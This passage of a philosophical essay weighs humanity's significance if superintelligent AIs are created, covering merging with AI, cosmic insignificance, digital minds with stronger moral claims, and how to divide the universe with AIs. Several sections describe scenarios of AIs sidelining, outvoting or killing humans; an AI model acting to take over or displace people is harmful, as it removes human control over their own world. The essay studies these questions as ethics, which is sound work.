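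Yudkowsky could reply that the Minds should be compared with people who have spent centuries growing wiser, since he isn't proposing to put present-day humans in charge of a galaxy. But growing more intelligent doesn't necessarily make people less ambitious, and a tyrant with a Mind's abilities would be far worse than an ordinary one. The Culture can at least design its AIs to have better characters, though Banks admits that a few turn out badly and must accept redesign, a smaller role or exile. The choice therefore depends partly on whether it is easier to help a flawed mind grow up well, which humanity has tried billions of times with mixed results, or to make a good Mind from scratch, which it has never done.

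### Merging with AI

Another way to avoid living beneath greater minds is to become part of them. A few people in the Culture have their personalities transcribed into AIs when they die. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that living people merge with AI. He argued that if humans and AIs both want to be the dominant species and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to form one team whose members all care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, we would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed, so Altman was worried about humans being sidelined as well as about conflict.

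He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. This is a discouraging start, since he said he became extremely addicted to the internet and had to make a real effort to resist it. His experience suggests that the algorithms were controlling his behavior more than he was.

Altman said the merge could mean electrodes in our brains or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that friendship isn't a true merge. This seems right, since people in the Culture can befriend Minds without gaining any of their powers. Electrodes might go further, but if the artificial part did nearly all the thinking, the human part might have little say in what the merged mind decided.

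The idea of merging with machines still has supporters. The newsletter Hyperdimensional says it is hard to imagine how humans will keep their grasp on the world without new technology, including a faster "fusion of man and machine". Altman has more recently used milder language. According to The Nation (2026), he wrote on May 1, 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Using a tool is different from merging with it, so he may have changed his mind or only been describing a nearer goal.

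The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) notes that people who want to go beyond the human tend to describe this as both a contest and fate. Altman's post does too. He says the process probably can't be stopped, but also that we have to figure out what a successful merge looks like. Both can be true if we can still influence the form of a merge we can't prevent, but competition may leave us little influence.

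That strengthens Schmidhuber's point, in his Scientific American essay, that uploads could compete with AIs only by changing beyond recognition. Great change isn't always a loss. Nobody regrets that a woman of forty is hardly recognizable as the baby she once was. But much of her growth came through people and things she cared about. An upload in Schmidhuber's future would have to drop whatever slowed it down, which might include its fondness for its brother or its love of the piano. After enough such changes, a successful upload might share little with the original person except a name.

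Yudkowsky's fences and clocks are meant to prevent this kind of race. If people merged with AIs without such limits, they could keep up only on Schmidhuber's terms. With limits, they might keep more of themselves, but Altman's single team would need rules about how fast its members could change, and someone powerful enough to enforce them.

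## The case that hopes and fears alike overrate humanity's place

People who want to hold back greater minds, become them or merge with them all assume that humans now have a central role worth protecting. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* expresses the underlying fear that carbon-based life will become "a small footnote in the cosmic story" if our digital descendants decide where the universe is going. Some philosophers, and at least one prominent AI researcher, would reply that our role was never as large as we thought. On this view, many people who are hopeful about superintelligence make the same mistake as people who dread it.

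### Four stories with humans in the middle

In the war story, machines turn on us, and we matter enough to be their enemy. In the servant story, superintelligence exists for our benefit. In the heir story, it carries our legacy into space and honors us for it. In the curiosity story, it studies and protects us because it finds us so interesting.

For the war story to be true, AIs must want something we could keep from them, and we must be strong enough to put up a fight. Both assumptions are about facts rather than values. Goldstein's model of war suggests that we would be strong enough only while AIs are near our level. Rejecting the war story doesn't make anyone safer, since a superintelligence could still kill us as a side effect. Someone can fear this without believing that humans matter most. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement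 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours.

The servant story includes the prediction that people can build a superintelligence that wants to serve them and will go on wanting to. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect this for a while: he estimates that 95% of AI research is about making human lives easier, because companies have to sell people things they want. But he thinks AIs that only imitate humans will never be as smart as AIs that are free to set their own goals, as babies do when they invent experiments, and he expects these freer AIs to leave for space eventually. He may be wrong about what makes an AI smart, since the most capable models so far have learned largely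 from human writing and from tasks that people chose for them. The story also includes the assumption that a superintelligence *ought* to serve us, which is easy to accept if it is a tool with no interests of its own, but much harder otherwise.

Drucker Forum's *Why we shouldn't be concerned about the 'AI takeover'*, a 2018 post by an employee of the software company SAP, gives a plain version of the heir story. It grants that a superintelligence might ignore us, exploit us or kill us, but concludes that "we have nothing to lose", because even then it could not deny its human origins. That is true but not very consoling, since descent doesn't ensure good treatment. Humans descend from fish and still eat them. For the heir story to give people what they want from it, AIs would have to preserve something we value, such as music or kindness, and perhaps also remember us with gratitude. Nobody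 has much evidence about whether they would. The story also makes a value judgment, that a successor's achievements would count as a success for us. A dying composer may reasonably feel this about her pupils, but it would probably not be reasonable to feel it about a successor that killed us.

Schmidhuber dismisses most science fiction plots as unrealistically human-centric, but he tells a version of the curiosity story himself. In the talk, he predicts that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization. He expects only AI historians to care about the details, though, and thinks his own work will look like a tiny part of that history. He also expects the interest to fade once AIs understand how life works. In his Scientific American essay, he predicts that even before then, most of them will care more about what they can do in space.

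Even lasting curiosity might not protect us. Historians study Rome through inscriptions and coins, without living Romans, and AIs with good enough records might not need living humans either. An entomologist may be fascinated by a beetle and still pin it to a board. The comforting story therefore rests on the factual assumptions that AIs would stay curious, need living people to satisfy their curiosity, and study them gently. People who take comfort in it may also assume that humans *deserve* the attention, but even if they do, AIs might not give it.

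### Why size doesn't settle significance

Someone who gives up these stories may conclude that humans never mattered. Schmidhuber's sense of scale encourages this conclusion. He calls the 13,000 years of civilization a flash, since they are about a millionth of the universe's history.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought such comparisons prove nothing. In "The Absurd" (1971), he considers the common complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If that is true, he replies, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He also rejects the arguments that our lives are absurd because they are short or because we are small. A life that is absurd at seventy years would presumably be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever, and it isn't clear why our lives would be any less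 absurd if we were large enough to fill the universe.

Nagel traces the feeling of absurdity to a conflict between taking our lives seriously, which we can't help doing, and our ability to step back and see that we have no final justification for the things we take seriously. A mouse can't step back in this way, so its life isn't absurd in the same way. An AI that could reflect on itself presumably could, and it might find its conquest of the galaxy as open to doubt as we find our careers. If so, the feeling doesn't depend on how large a part humans play in the cosmos, and losing that part wouldn't cause it.

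He also doubts that we can gain significance by serving something greater than ourselves. Suppose we learned that other creatures were raising us for food. We would have a role in a larger enterprise, but few of us would find our lives more meaningful for it. A role can give our lives significance only if we can see why the larger enterprise matters. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's consolation that humans are an important step on the universe's path toward complexity, because someone who doesn't already care where the path leads has no reason to be consoled.

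### How significance could be diluted

Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that size is irrelevant but thinks we could still be significant or insignificant on a cosmic scale. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013) begins with the value that things have in themselves. Pain is bad because of what it is like, so a given pain is just as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one.

He then distinguishes value from significance. A thing is significant if it makes enough difference to deserve attention, and how much it deserves depends on what else is in view. A stain on your suit may deserve some attention on an ordinary day, but none while you witness a terrible tragedy. Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* gives the example of the playwright Ben Jonson, who would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had been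 exactly the same.

Cosmic significance is how much attention a thing deserves when we consider everything that exists. Williams thought this idea made no sense without God. Kahane replies that this confuses the range of things we are considering with the source of value. People who think all value comes from human attitudes can still ask how much of it there is in everything that exists, just as people who don't believe that numbers exist independently of us can still calculate the age of the universe.

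We still need to find out what else in the universe has value. Most of the universe is empty space, and if a lifeless gas giant explodes, nothing of value is lost. Kahane compares us to someone crying out in pain. Her pain is easily overlooked in a ward full of other sufferers, but if she is alone, it makes no difference whether she is in a closet or a vast hall.

Kahane argues that if there is no life elsewhere, all the value in the universe is on Earth, and life here is the most important thing there is. To conclude the same about humans in particular, he must also assume that they have far more value than other animals, which most people accept. If the universe is full of other civilizations, our significance is "massively diluted", and nobody knows yet which is true.

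Kahane therefore only partly agrees with people who think we overrate ourselves. He says that if we are alone, we don't take our existence seriously enough. He doesn't think this should flatter us, because in a universe with no other consciousness, even a snail's faint sentience would be precious.

The two papers are about God and aliens, but Kahane's account also applies to AI. Suppose that humans are alone in the universe, and set other animals aside for simplicity. Let the total value of human lives be 1, and let *A* be the total value of AI lives. The human share of all the value there is would then be

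1 / (1 + *A*)

At first *A* is 0, and the human share is 100%. The share falls to a half when *A* reaches 1, a hundredth when it reaches 99, and about one billionth when it reaches a billion. The value of human lives stays at 1 throughout, so no human is worse off. If the AIs experience nothing and have no value of their own, *A* stays at 0 and the human share never falls, however many galaxies they fill. In that case, people in safe sidelining would still be the most important thing in the universe.

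It isn't obvious that anyone should mind a smaller share. When a couple have a second child, the first child's share of the family's children falls from all to half, but she loses something only if her parents then neglect her. Each person is already just one of about eight billion, so even if humanity held only a billionth of all value, its share would be about eight times as large as one person's share of humanity today. Kahane says individuals really are insignificant, simply because there are so many other people.

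Rarity complicates the example slightly. In the earlier paper, Kahane says that being the only intelligent life would make us more valuable, just as an antique statue is worth more if few others like it survive. On that view, the arrival of AI minds would reduce our value as well as our share. In the later paper, which the example follows, he grants his critic David Benatar that a thing's value doesn't depend on what else of value exists, and bases the argument on comparison alone.

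The formula also leaves out the value that humans bring about. Kahane counts this too, and one way he measures a thing's importance is by asking how much value there would be without it. Without humans there would be no AIs, so by this measure humanity would be responsible for all the value in their lives. If those lives were miserable, humanity would have made the universe bad. This partly supports the heir story, because making AIs could be the most important thing humans ever did even if no AI honored them for it. But the credit or blame would belong to the people who made the AIs and those who came before them. Someone born into safe sidelining three centuries later would have contributed nothing.

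### Share or power?

Kahane's critics think he has misunderstood what people worry about. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, observes that famous laments about our insignificance dwell on how small and short-lived we are and never mention other civilizations. Imagining that we are alone makes him feel no better, and if anything worse. He thinks the real trouble is our lack of causal power. He suspects that if we could direct the course of stars and galaxies for our own purposes, we would feel "rather pleased with ourselves".

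Kahane answers with an imaginary device that changes the orbits of planets in distant galaxies where there is no life and never could be. The device would give us enormous power, but using it would make nothing better or worse. He doubts that anyone would want to use it to become significant. This is a good reply to someone who wants power for its own sake. But people who fear being sidelined mostly want a say in things that matter to them, such as whether a forest survives or where their grandchildren can live. Hughes's explanation fits their fear better, because they would lose the power to influence those things. The two accounts disagree most sharply about a universe run by machines that feel nothing, where humans would have all the significance in Kahane's sense and almost none of the power.

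Hughes doesn't think we should despair about our lack of cosmic power, because power is valuable only as a means, and the things we care about most, such as friendship and justice, hardly depend on controlling distant galaxies. The philosopher Josh Glasgow goes further in his book *The Significance Impulse*. According to Sonoma State University's *Josh Glasgow, Professor of Philosophy, Publishes New Book*, he argues that our cosmic unimportance is good news, because being especially significant wouldn't add to a person's well-being or sense of meaning. If he is right, humanity's share of cosmic power could fall to a billionth without anyone losing anything worth having.

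### Traditions with someone above us

Many people have believed that greater minds than ours already exist. Medieval Christian thinkers ranked everything in what historians call the great chain of being, which rises from stones through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential of them, held in the thirteenth century that angels grasp at once what humans have to work out by reasoning. He also thought that angels vastly outnumber material things and that each person has a guardian angel. An educated European of his time could believe all this without thinking that it made human life pointless.

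Kahane argues that if God exists, our value is negligible beside God's, and we are probably less significant than the angels and certainly less so than Satan. On his view, we could be central only if there is no God. Believers can accept this comparison without being troubled, because they think God's attention is unlimited. God could then care for each person as much as if there were nobody else, however small that person's share of the total value.

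Low rank also didn't stop medieval Christians from being human-centered in other ways. They believed that God had become a man, not an angel. *Intelligibility without meaning* notes that people used to think the universe had been built with humans in mind. Medieval Christians accepted a low rank, but they believed in a powerful protector who gave humans great moral weight. People facing a superintelligence can't assume they have such a protector.

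Modern secular philosophy may be more human-centered about moral weight than medieval theology was about rank. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that most philosophers give humans the highest moral standing there is, and that the phrase "full moral status" builds in this assumption. He asks whether some beings could stand higher. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that a "cosmic host" of powerful beings may already exist, with norms that we have moral and prudential reasons to respect. He thinks that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth might then be objectionable in the way that a person's selfishness is. Nobody has evidence that the host exists, but the proposal shows that a secular thinker can take seriously the idea of beings that rank above us, as theologians did with angels.

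A lower rank doesn't have to mean extinction, either. The astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that people confuse the food chain with the chain of being. He points out in *The penalty of Adams* (2026) that when cells with nuclei evolved, older and simpler cells such as bacteria gained more places to live. Mammals spread without wiping out birds or lizards. These examples make coexistence look possible, but they involve large groups of species, and humans are only one species. Animals also depend on bacteria to digest their food and enrich the soil, whereas a superintelligence might have no use for us.

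Some Chinese thinkers offer another way of living without supremacy. Bing Song, of the Berggruen Institute think tank, edited *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), in which Chinese philosophers discuss AI using Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas. Song thinks these traditions help explain why many Chinese philosophers are less alarmed by AI than Western writers, since none of the three treats humans as the masters of nature. In Confucian thought, humans form a triad with Heaven and Earth. The *Daodejing*, the founding text of Daoism, says that people model themselves on the earth, the earth on heaven, and heaven on the Way. In Buddhist cosmology, gods live much longer and more pleasantly than humans, but many Buddhists think it is better to be born human because the gods are too comfortable to seek awakening.

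Some of these traditions still give humans an important place. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, in the third century BCE, called humans the noblest beings in the world because they have a sense of duty. The triad also gives humans the task of helping Heaven and Earth nourish living things. It includes humans without ranking them first, so a Confucian could be untroubled by a mind greater than ours and still object if it took over this work. Old texts are also weak evidence of how people in China feel about AI today, and cross-cultural experiments are a better guide.

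### Losing a role on Earth

The main objection is that we can lose a role on Earth even if we never had one in the cosmos. A small port's harbormaster, who never commanded the ocean, still loses something when the town gives her job to someone else. Humans govern most of what happens on this planet, and under safe sidelining they would no longer do so.

The objection is sound, and Nagel's argument strengthens it. If being small doesn't make our lives trivial, it doesn't make our losses trivial either. Schmidhuber can't console people for losing control of their planet by pointing out how little of the universe it takes up, just as a map of the Pacific wouldn't console the harbormaster. Hughes's remark that "Most of what matters to us is right here on Earth" is comforting about galaxies we never controlled, but it gives us more reason to care who controls the Earth.

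But the loss may be smaller than Arena's image of a footnote suggests. Suppose AIs settled every other star but left humans to govern the Earth and had no power to overrule them. Humans would still make every decision they make now, and would lose only the prospect of deciding what happened elsewhere. People can mind losing a prospect, as a disinherited son does, but few now make plans that depend on ruling other stars, and many who fear being sidelined would probably accept this arrangement if they could trust it. They object to losing control of the Earth, and that objection doesn't depend on overrating humanity's place in the universe. Someone who would reject the arrangement even with a perfect guarantee wants humans to have a role they have never had, and needs some other reason for thinking it should be theirs.

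## Does it matter whether the future's value is human?

Whether a galaxy full of people would be better than a galaxy full of machines depends on what the machines are like and on whether what is good for them counts as much as what is good for us. Value is impersonal if it counts the same whoever has it. A doctor treats health as an impersonal value when she sees patients in order of need. Partiality means giving someone extra weight because of one's relationship to them, as the same doctor does when she goes home early to look after her sick son.

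A person who cares only about impersonal value could find a future in which humans are safely sidelined either wonderful or dreadful. If AIs across the universe led rich and happy lives, she would have little to regret. If they felt nothing and had no good of their own, she would see almost everything beyond Earth as a waste. But she would be just as pleased for another intelligent species to have good lives there as for humans to have them.

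Someone partial to humans might mind the empty galaxies less than an impartial person would. The people he loves are safe and prosperous, and lifeless galaxies don't harm them. He would have a complaint only if his partiality extended to humans who never existed, and ordinary partiality doesn't. Parents put the children they have before other people's, but few think they should have as many children as possible.

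### Minds with stronger claims than ours

Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that equal concern for everyone might leave humans with very little. They assume engineers could build digital minds, meaning AIs with experiences and desires. Such a mind could be a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being than any human could from the same resources. It could also be a "super-patient", which has a higher moral status than humans, so its headache would count for more than an equally painful human one.

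Digital minds might need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. They might also enjoy life more. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of further offspring, but no single meal could improve its chances nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance in digital minds.

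Some of the possible minds are hard to take seriously. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist would have a high level of well-being, but few people would close a hospital to make more copies of it. Dismissing such cases doesn't remove the problem, because engineers could also build minds that wanted friendship, knowledge and achievement, and supply these in virtual worlds using far fewer resources than humans need to get them.

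The problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being. Suppose a government pays every resident the same basic income, and AIs count as residents. As the AIs multiplied, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs for food, though it might still be enough to keep a digital mind running. As under Goldstein's proposal, the AIs could also outvote humans and rewrite tax and property law. Many people accept equal aid, equal votes and the freedom to have children, but these principles are compatible only while nobody can have huge numbers of children very quickly.

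Humans could keep more for themselves by favoring their own kind, perhaps out of the loyalty that Williams describes. Favoring those we are close to wouldn't be enough because, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, AIs who worked as our advisers and assistants might have closer ties to us than human strangers on the other side of the world.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose a loaf of bread gives a villager 10 units of well-being and a monster 1,000. Giving the monster the villager's loaf raises the total by 990, so a utilitarian should hand over every loaf, including those that keep the villagers alive. Nozick offered this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such beings. They agree that a simple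 utilitarian view would require humans to give up everything and perish once no longer useful, but they don't recommend this.

A single digital mind's interests might outweigh a human's, or the interests of many digital minds might do so together. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom's paper for not separating these cases. The distinction matters because it is easy to refuse to starve a village for one ecstatic giant, but harder to refuse ten people seats in a lifeboat so that one passenger can lie down. Large numbers can be prevented, however, by limiting copying in advance. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, we would restrict that too. Someone who duplicated herself might also have to share her vote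 with the duplicates.

Nozick's own answer was that people have rights, so nobody may take the villager's loaf however much the monster would enjoy it. Rights protect what people already have, but they are less help in deciding who should get things that nobody owns yet, which includes almost all of the universe. A monster might have the best claim to an unowned galaxy without taking anything from anyone.

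### Would greater minds outrank us?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there could be super-patients. In a 2009 paper, he argued that moral status has a threshold, which a being reaches if it can act on reasons and answer to others for what it does. Everyone who reaches the threshold is a person, and all persons have the same status however well they reason. Buchanan expects that an AI or an altered human with far greater powers would be a more capable person with the same moral status as any other.

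Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there may be further thresholds of moral status above ours. A language school puts students of somewhat different ability into the same intermediate Spanish class, but sends a much better student to the advanced one. Similarly, all humans might have equal status because the differences between us are modest, and a mind that differed from us much more might still rank higher. Buchanan answers that nobody has explained what the higher status would require. Agar thinks we shouldn't expect to be able to explain it, because it might require a kind of reasoning that we lack and so couldn't properly understand.

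He thinks we should defer to smarter minds about moral status, as weak students defer to mathematicians who tell them that 0.999… equals 1. But the mathematicians gain nothing if the students believe them, whereas a mind that claimed to outrank us would benefit if we agreed. Humans have the opposite bias, toward believing that moral status has a single threshold, which we have already passed.

Buchanan also thinks persons are inviolable, and it is hard to see how any being could have a higher status than that. Agar borrows an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks inviolability comes in degrees. Many people would accept sacrificing a few power plant workers if this were the only way to save a town from a nuclear disaster. It might be wrong to sacrifice a being of higher status even then.

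Even if Buchanan is right, equal status doesn't imply equal shares. Two patients in an emergency room have the same status, but the one who is bleeding heavily gets more of the blood. Buchanan's threshold would rule out super-patients, but an AI could still be a super-beneficiary, equal to us in status but with a claim to a larger share because it had more to gain or lose.

Agar concludes that we should avoid creating beings of higher status, because their needs would take precedence over ours. Someone who thinks impersonal value gives us reason to create good lives will reply that this gives up most of the value the future could hold. They disagree partly about whether morality is only about making people happy or also, as the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, about making happy people. If only people who exist now counted, we would have no moral reason to protect later generations from climate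 change, so few people accept that view without qualification. A more moderate view counts everyone but gives existing people extra weight.

### Whether AIs feel anything

Most of these claims depend on AIs having experiences. On some accounts of moral status, an AI that pursued goals could have interests without feeling anything. But many people would find it strange to give up food or land for a being that couldn't enjoy having them or mind going without them.

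Scientists don't agree on how to tell whether a machine has experiences. In April 2025, *Nature* published a large team's test of two leading theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, which software might also do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, so an ordinary computer would have hardly any, whatever program it ran. The researchers agreed on predictions with supporters of both theories, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. The results contradicted some of each theory's predictions, so the experiment did not settle which theory was right or what either implies about machines.

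An AI's answer to whether it has feelings is weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a less direct test. He planted a pattern of activity representing a particular concept inside Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best-performing model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that a model can sometimes report on its own internal states, but a system can do that without having experiences, as a car's dashboard does, and Lindsey did not claim to have found experience. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that described the model's moral status as a serious and unresolved question.

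Even if we knew whether today's models have experiences, we wouldn't know whether the AIs that settled other galaxies would. Their designers, human or otherwise, might build them with or without experiences.

### If humans keep one galaxy

Nobody can reach the whole universe, because space is expanding. On the standard cosmological model, even light that leaves Earth today will never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within this limit, and rounds the figure to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. Spacecraft traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could get only a tenth as far, so they could reach about a thousandth of the volume, or 20 million galaxies. The limit may not apply if the expansion eventually stops accelerating.

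Suppose humans keep one of the 20 billion galaxies and AIs take the rest. If value grows in proportion to resources and only human value counts, the share of the possible value that remains is

1 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.00000000005

or 5 parts in 100 billion. But the first good lives might matter more than later ones, so that value approaches a ceiling. Let *x* be the number of galaxies that humans fill with good lives, and let the value be

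*x* / (*x* + 1)

One galaxy then yields a value of 1/2, and 20 billion galaxies yield almost exactly 1, so humans who keep one galaxy keep half of the possible value. If AI lives count as much as human lives and are just as good, the total value is the same whoever has the other galaxies.

The figure of one half is uncertain because it depends on measuring *x* in galaxies. In safe sidelining, humans keep only Earth. Even if they had the whole solar system, which is roughly a hundred-billionth of a galaxy, the same formula would give them about one part in 100 billion. To give them half, we would have to measure *x* in solar systems. Astronomy can't settle which unit to use. The choice depends on how many flourishing people would be enough that doubling their number would add little value, and people's intuitions about this may be vague and may differ.

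Judging the future by humans' tiny share of resources is also hard to reconcile with the usual reason for thinking that value is proportional to resources, which is that each good life counts the same, wherever and whenever someone lives it. That reason applies to AI lives as well if AIs have experiences. Someone who counts only human lives because she is sure that AIs feel nothing is consistent. But if she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI lives would be as good as ours, and that otherwise they would be worth nothing, she should expect about 30% of the possible value to remain. The expected value could be negative if she thought there was a serious chance that the AIs would suffer.

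Partiality toward humans can greatly change how much value is lost. If a human life counts for twice as much as an equally good AI life, and a galaxy full of AI lives is worth 1, then filling every galaxy with humans would be worth 40 billion. Leaving humans one galaxy and AIs the rest would be worth about 20 billion, so half of the value would be lost even though AI lives counted. But this assumes that partiality gives us a reason to create more humans, and most parents' partiality toward their children doesn't give them a reason to have more children.

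These calculations give humans little reason to hurry. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies we could now reach beyond our range, and a delay of ten million years about 0.2%. Humans would therefore lose very little value by following Yudkowsky's proposal that they grow wiser before they make greater minds, even if value is proportional to resources.

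### Should value have a ceiling?

In their 2025 series "Better Futures", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how hard it would be to reach a future almost as good as the best we could achieve. The second essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), measures a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best one and a 50% chance of extinction.

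The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. If value is proportional to resources and this utopia never spreads beyond our solar system, a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise would be better than a guaranteed utopia. Hardly anyone would want to take that gamble on everyone's behalf, which is a good reason to think value has a ceiling.

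But a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would make almost no difference. Suppose aliens already fill a trillion galaxies with good lives. The universe is then so near the ceiling that the curve is almost straight over the small part that humans can affect. If *x* in the formula counts alien galaxies too, one human galaxy adds about 5.1 parts in 100 billion of the value that 20 billion would add, compared with 5 parts in 100 billion without a ceiling.

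One way around this is to apply the ceiling only to the difference our own civilization makes, as the formula did when *x* counted only human galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this also has problems. It can lead someone to reject an option that gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching any given level of total value. It also leaves open how to treat suffering. Suppose our civilization fills 20 billion galaxies with good lives and one with misery. Applying the formula to the good and the bad separately gives about 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the one bad galaxy cancels half the value of all the others.

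We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, and the one bad galaxy would then hardly matter. But a million good galaxies and a million bad ones would add up to zero, and adding one more good galaxy would raise the result to half the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much. They conclude that on most plausible views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

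Their argument is strongest against people who expect a ceiling to make things simple. It is weaker as a case for proportional value, since the jump from zero to a half seems no stranger than risking everyone's life on a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the ceiling applies to good and bad separately, and AI suffering counts, then one galaxy of miserable AIs would reduce the future's value as much as confining humans to a single galaxy. People who accept separate ceilings should therefore worry at least as much about how AIs treat one another as about who owns the stars.

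Someone who can't decide between proportional value and a ceiling might want to average the answers, but that requires a common scale. Setting the best possible future at 1 on both views has a result that Moorhouse and MacAskill reasonably call absurd. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, that discovery would have cut the weight of proportional value in a decision about a fixed number of lives to less than a billionth of what it had been. Other scales give proportional value more influence, but they lead to conflicting conclusions about which risks are worth taking.

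### A division both sides might accept

People may not need to agree on what is valuable if they can agree on how to divide the universe. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries (beings that derive far more well-being from resources than humans do), and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, the uneven split loses only about 0.01% of the possible value. They guess that from an ordinary human perspective it might be at least 90% as good as having everything, because AI could make even that small share astronomically rich.

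With 20 billion galaxies, 0.01% is 2 million, which makes it possible to see who would object:

| Humans keep | Share of possible value if it is proportional and only human value counts | Share if it has a ceiling, *x*/(*x* + 1), and only human value counts |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system | about 5 in 10²² | about 1 in 100 billion |
| One galaxy | 5 in 100 billion | one half |
| 2 million galaxies | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99995% |

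Someone who counts only human value, but thinks it stops growing beyond some amount of resources, would see almost no loss in splitting resources with AIs. The split would be a disaster only for people who count only human value and think it is proportional to resources. They would probably also need to be very confident that AIs feel nothing.

An attractive division may be possible, but it won't come about unless people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in MacAskill and Moorhouse's series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight.

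They would also have to keep the arrangement in place once humans were a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of AIs who have good lives and want to preserve it. They compare humans with other minorities whom people protect at considerable expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Building minds to want this is harder to defend than protecting rhinos, since we would be uneasy about parents who engineered a child to enjoy supporting them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural starting point, whereas programmers have to give an AI some preferences. That is true, but having to choose an AI's preferences doesn't by itself justify choosing ones that benefit us. A guardian who has to choose a child's school still shouldn't choose the one that pays him a commission. The best defense of the plan may be that humans would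 ask for very little. An AI that willingly left them one part in 10,000 would still have nearly all of its life and resources to itself.

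## Does a good life depend on being needed?

Owning two million galaxies would make humans extremely rich, but would not give them anything useful to do. Some people think having nothing useful to do would spoil even a safe and prosperous life, because each of us needs to contribute something that would otherwise be missing.

Suppose a woman leads the volunteer mountain rescue team in her valley. Her work is useful, because walkers would die without it. It is an achievement, because she took years to learn how to find someone on a cliff in fog. It brings her recognition from neighbors, who thank her in the shop. It also gives her a part in a larger story, because her grandfather helped found the team and she is training the teenagers who will run it after her. Then the region buys drones that can find any lost walker and carry them down within ten minutes. Her work immediately stops being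 useful. She can still climb the cliff in fog, but nobody there needs her to rescue them. Her neighbors may admire her for the rest of her life, but they probably won't admire the teenagers in the same way, and the teenagers may see little point in training.

"People need to be needed" could refer to any of these losses. A better machine directly removes only her usefulness, because only that depends on what would happen without her. The recognition and the story suffer as a result, since people thanked her for saving lives and the team existed to save them. Achievement probably depends least on usefulness, since climbers enjoy climbing cliffs even when nobody at the top needs rescuing. Many retired people live well without being useful to strangers, but nearly all of them were useful once, so they tell us little about people who never would be.

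### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well. They would then live in what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that most earlier utopias still had problems, but people handled them better. For example, a country with excellent free health care still needs doctors, while Bostrom's utopia would not.

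Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy, as Chace explains in a review of Bostrom's book, means that there are no jobs for humans. Bostrom considers this the more superficial problem because people could build a culture around leisure, as some privileged classes have done. Governments would still have to decide how to respond. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) asks whether they should only replace lost wages, perhaps with a basic income, or also guarantee jobs because work gives people a meaning that nothing else can. Guaranteeing jobs would favor one view of the good life, and many liberals want the state to stay neutral among such views. A guaranteed job that a machine could do better would give people company and a routine, but it wouldn't make them useful.

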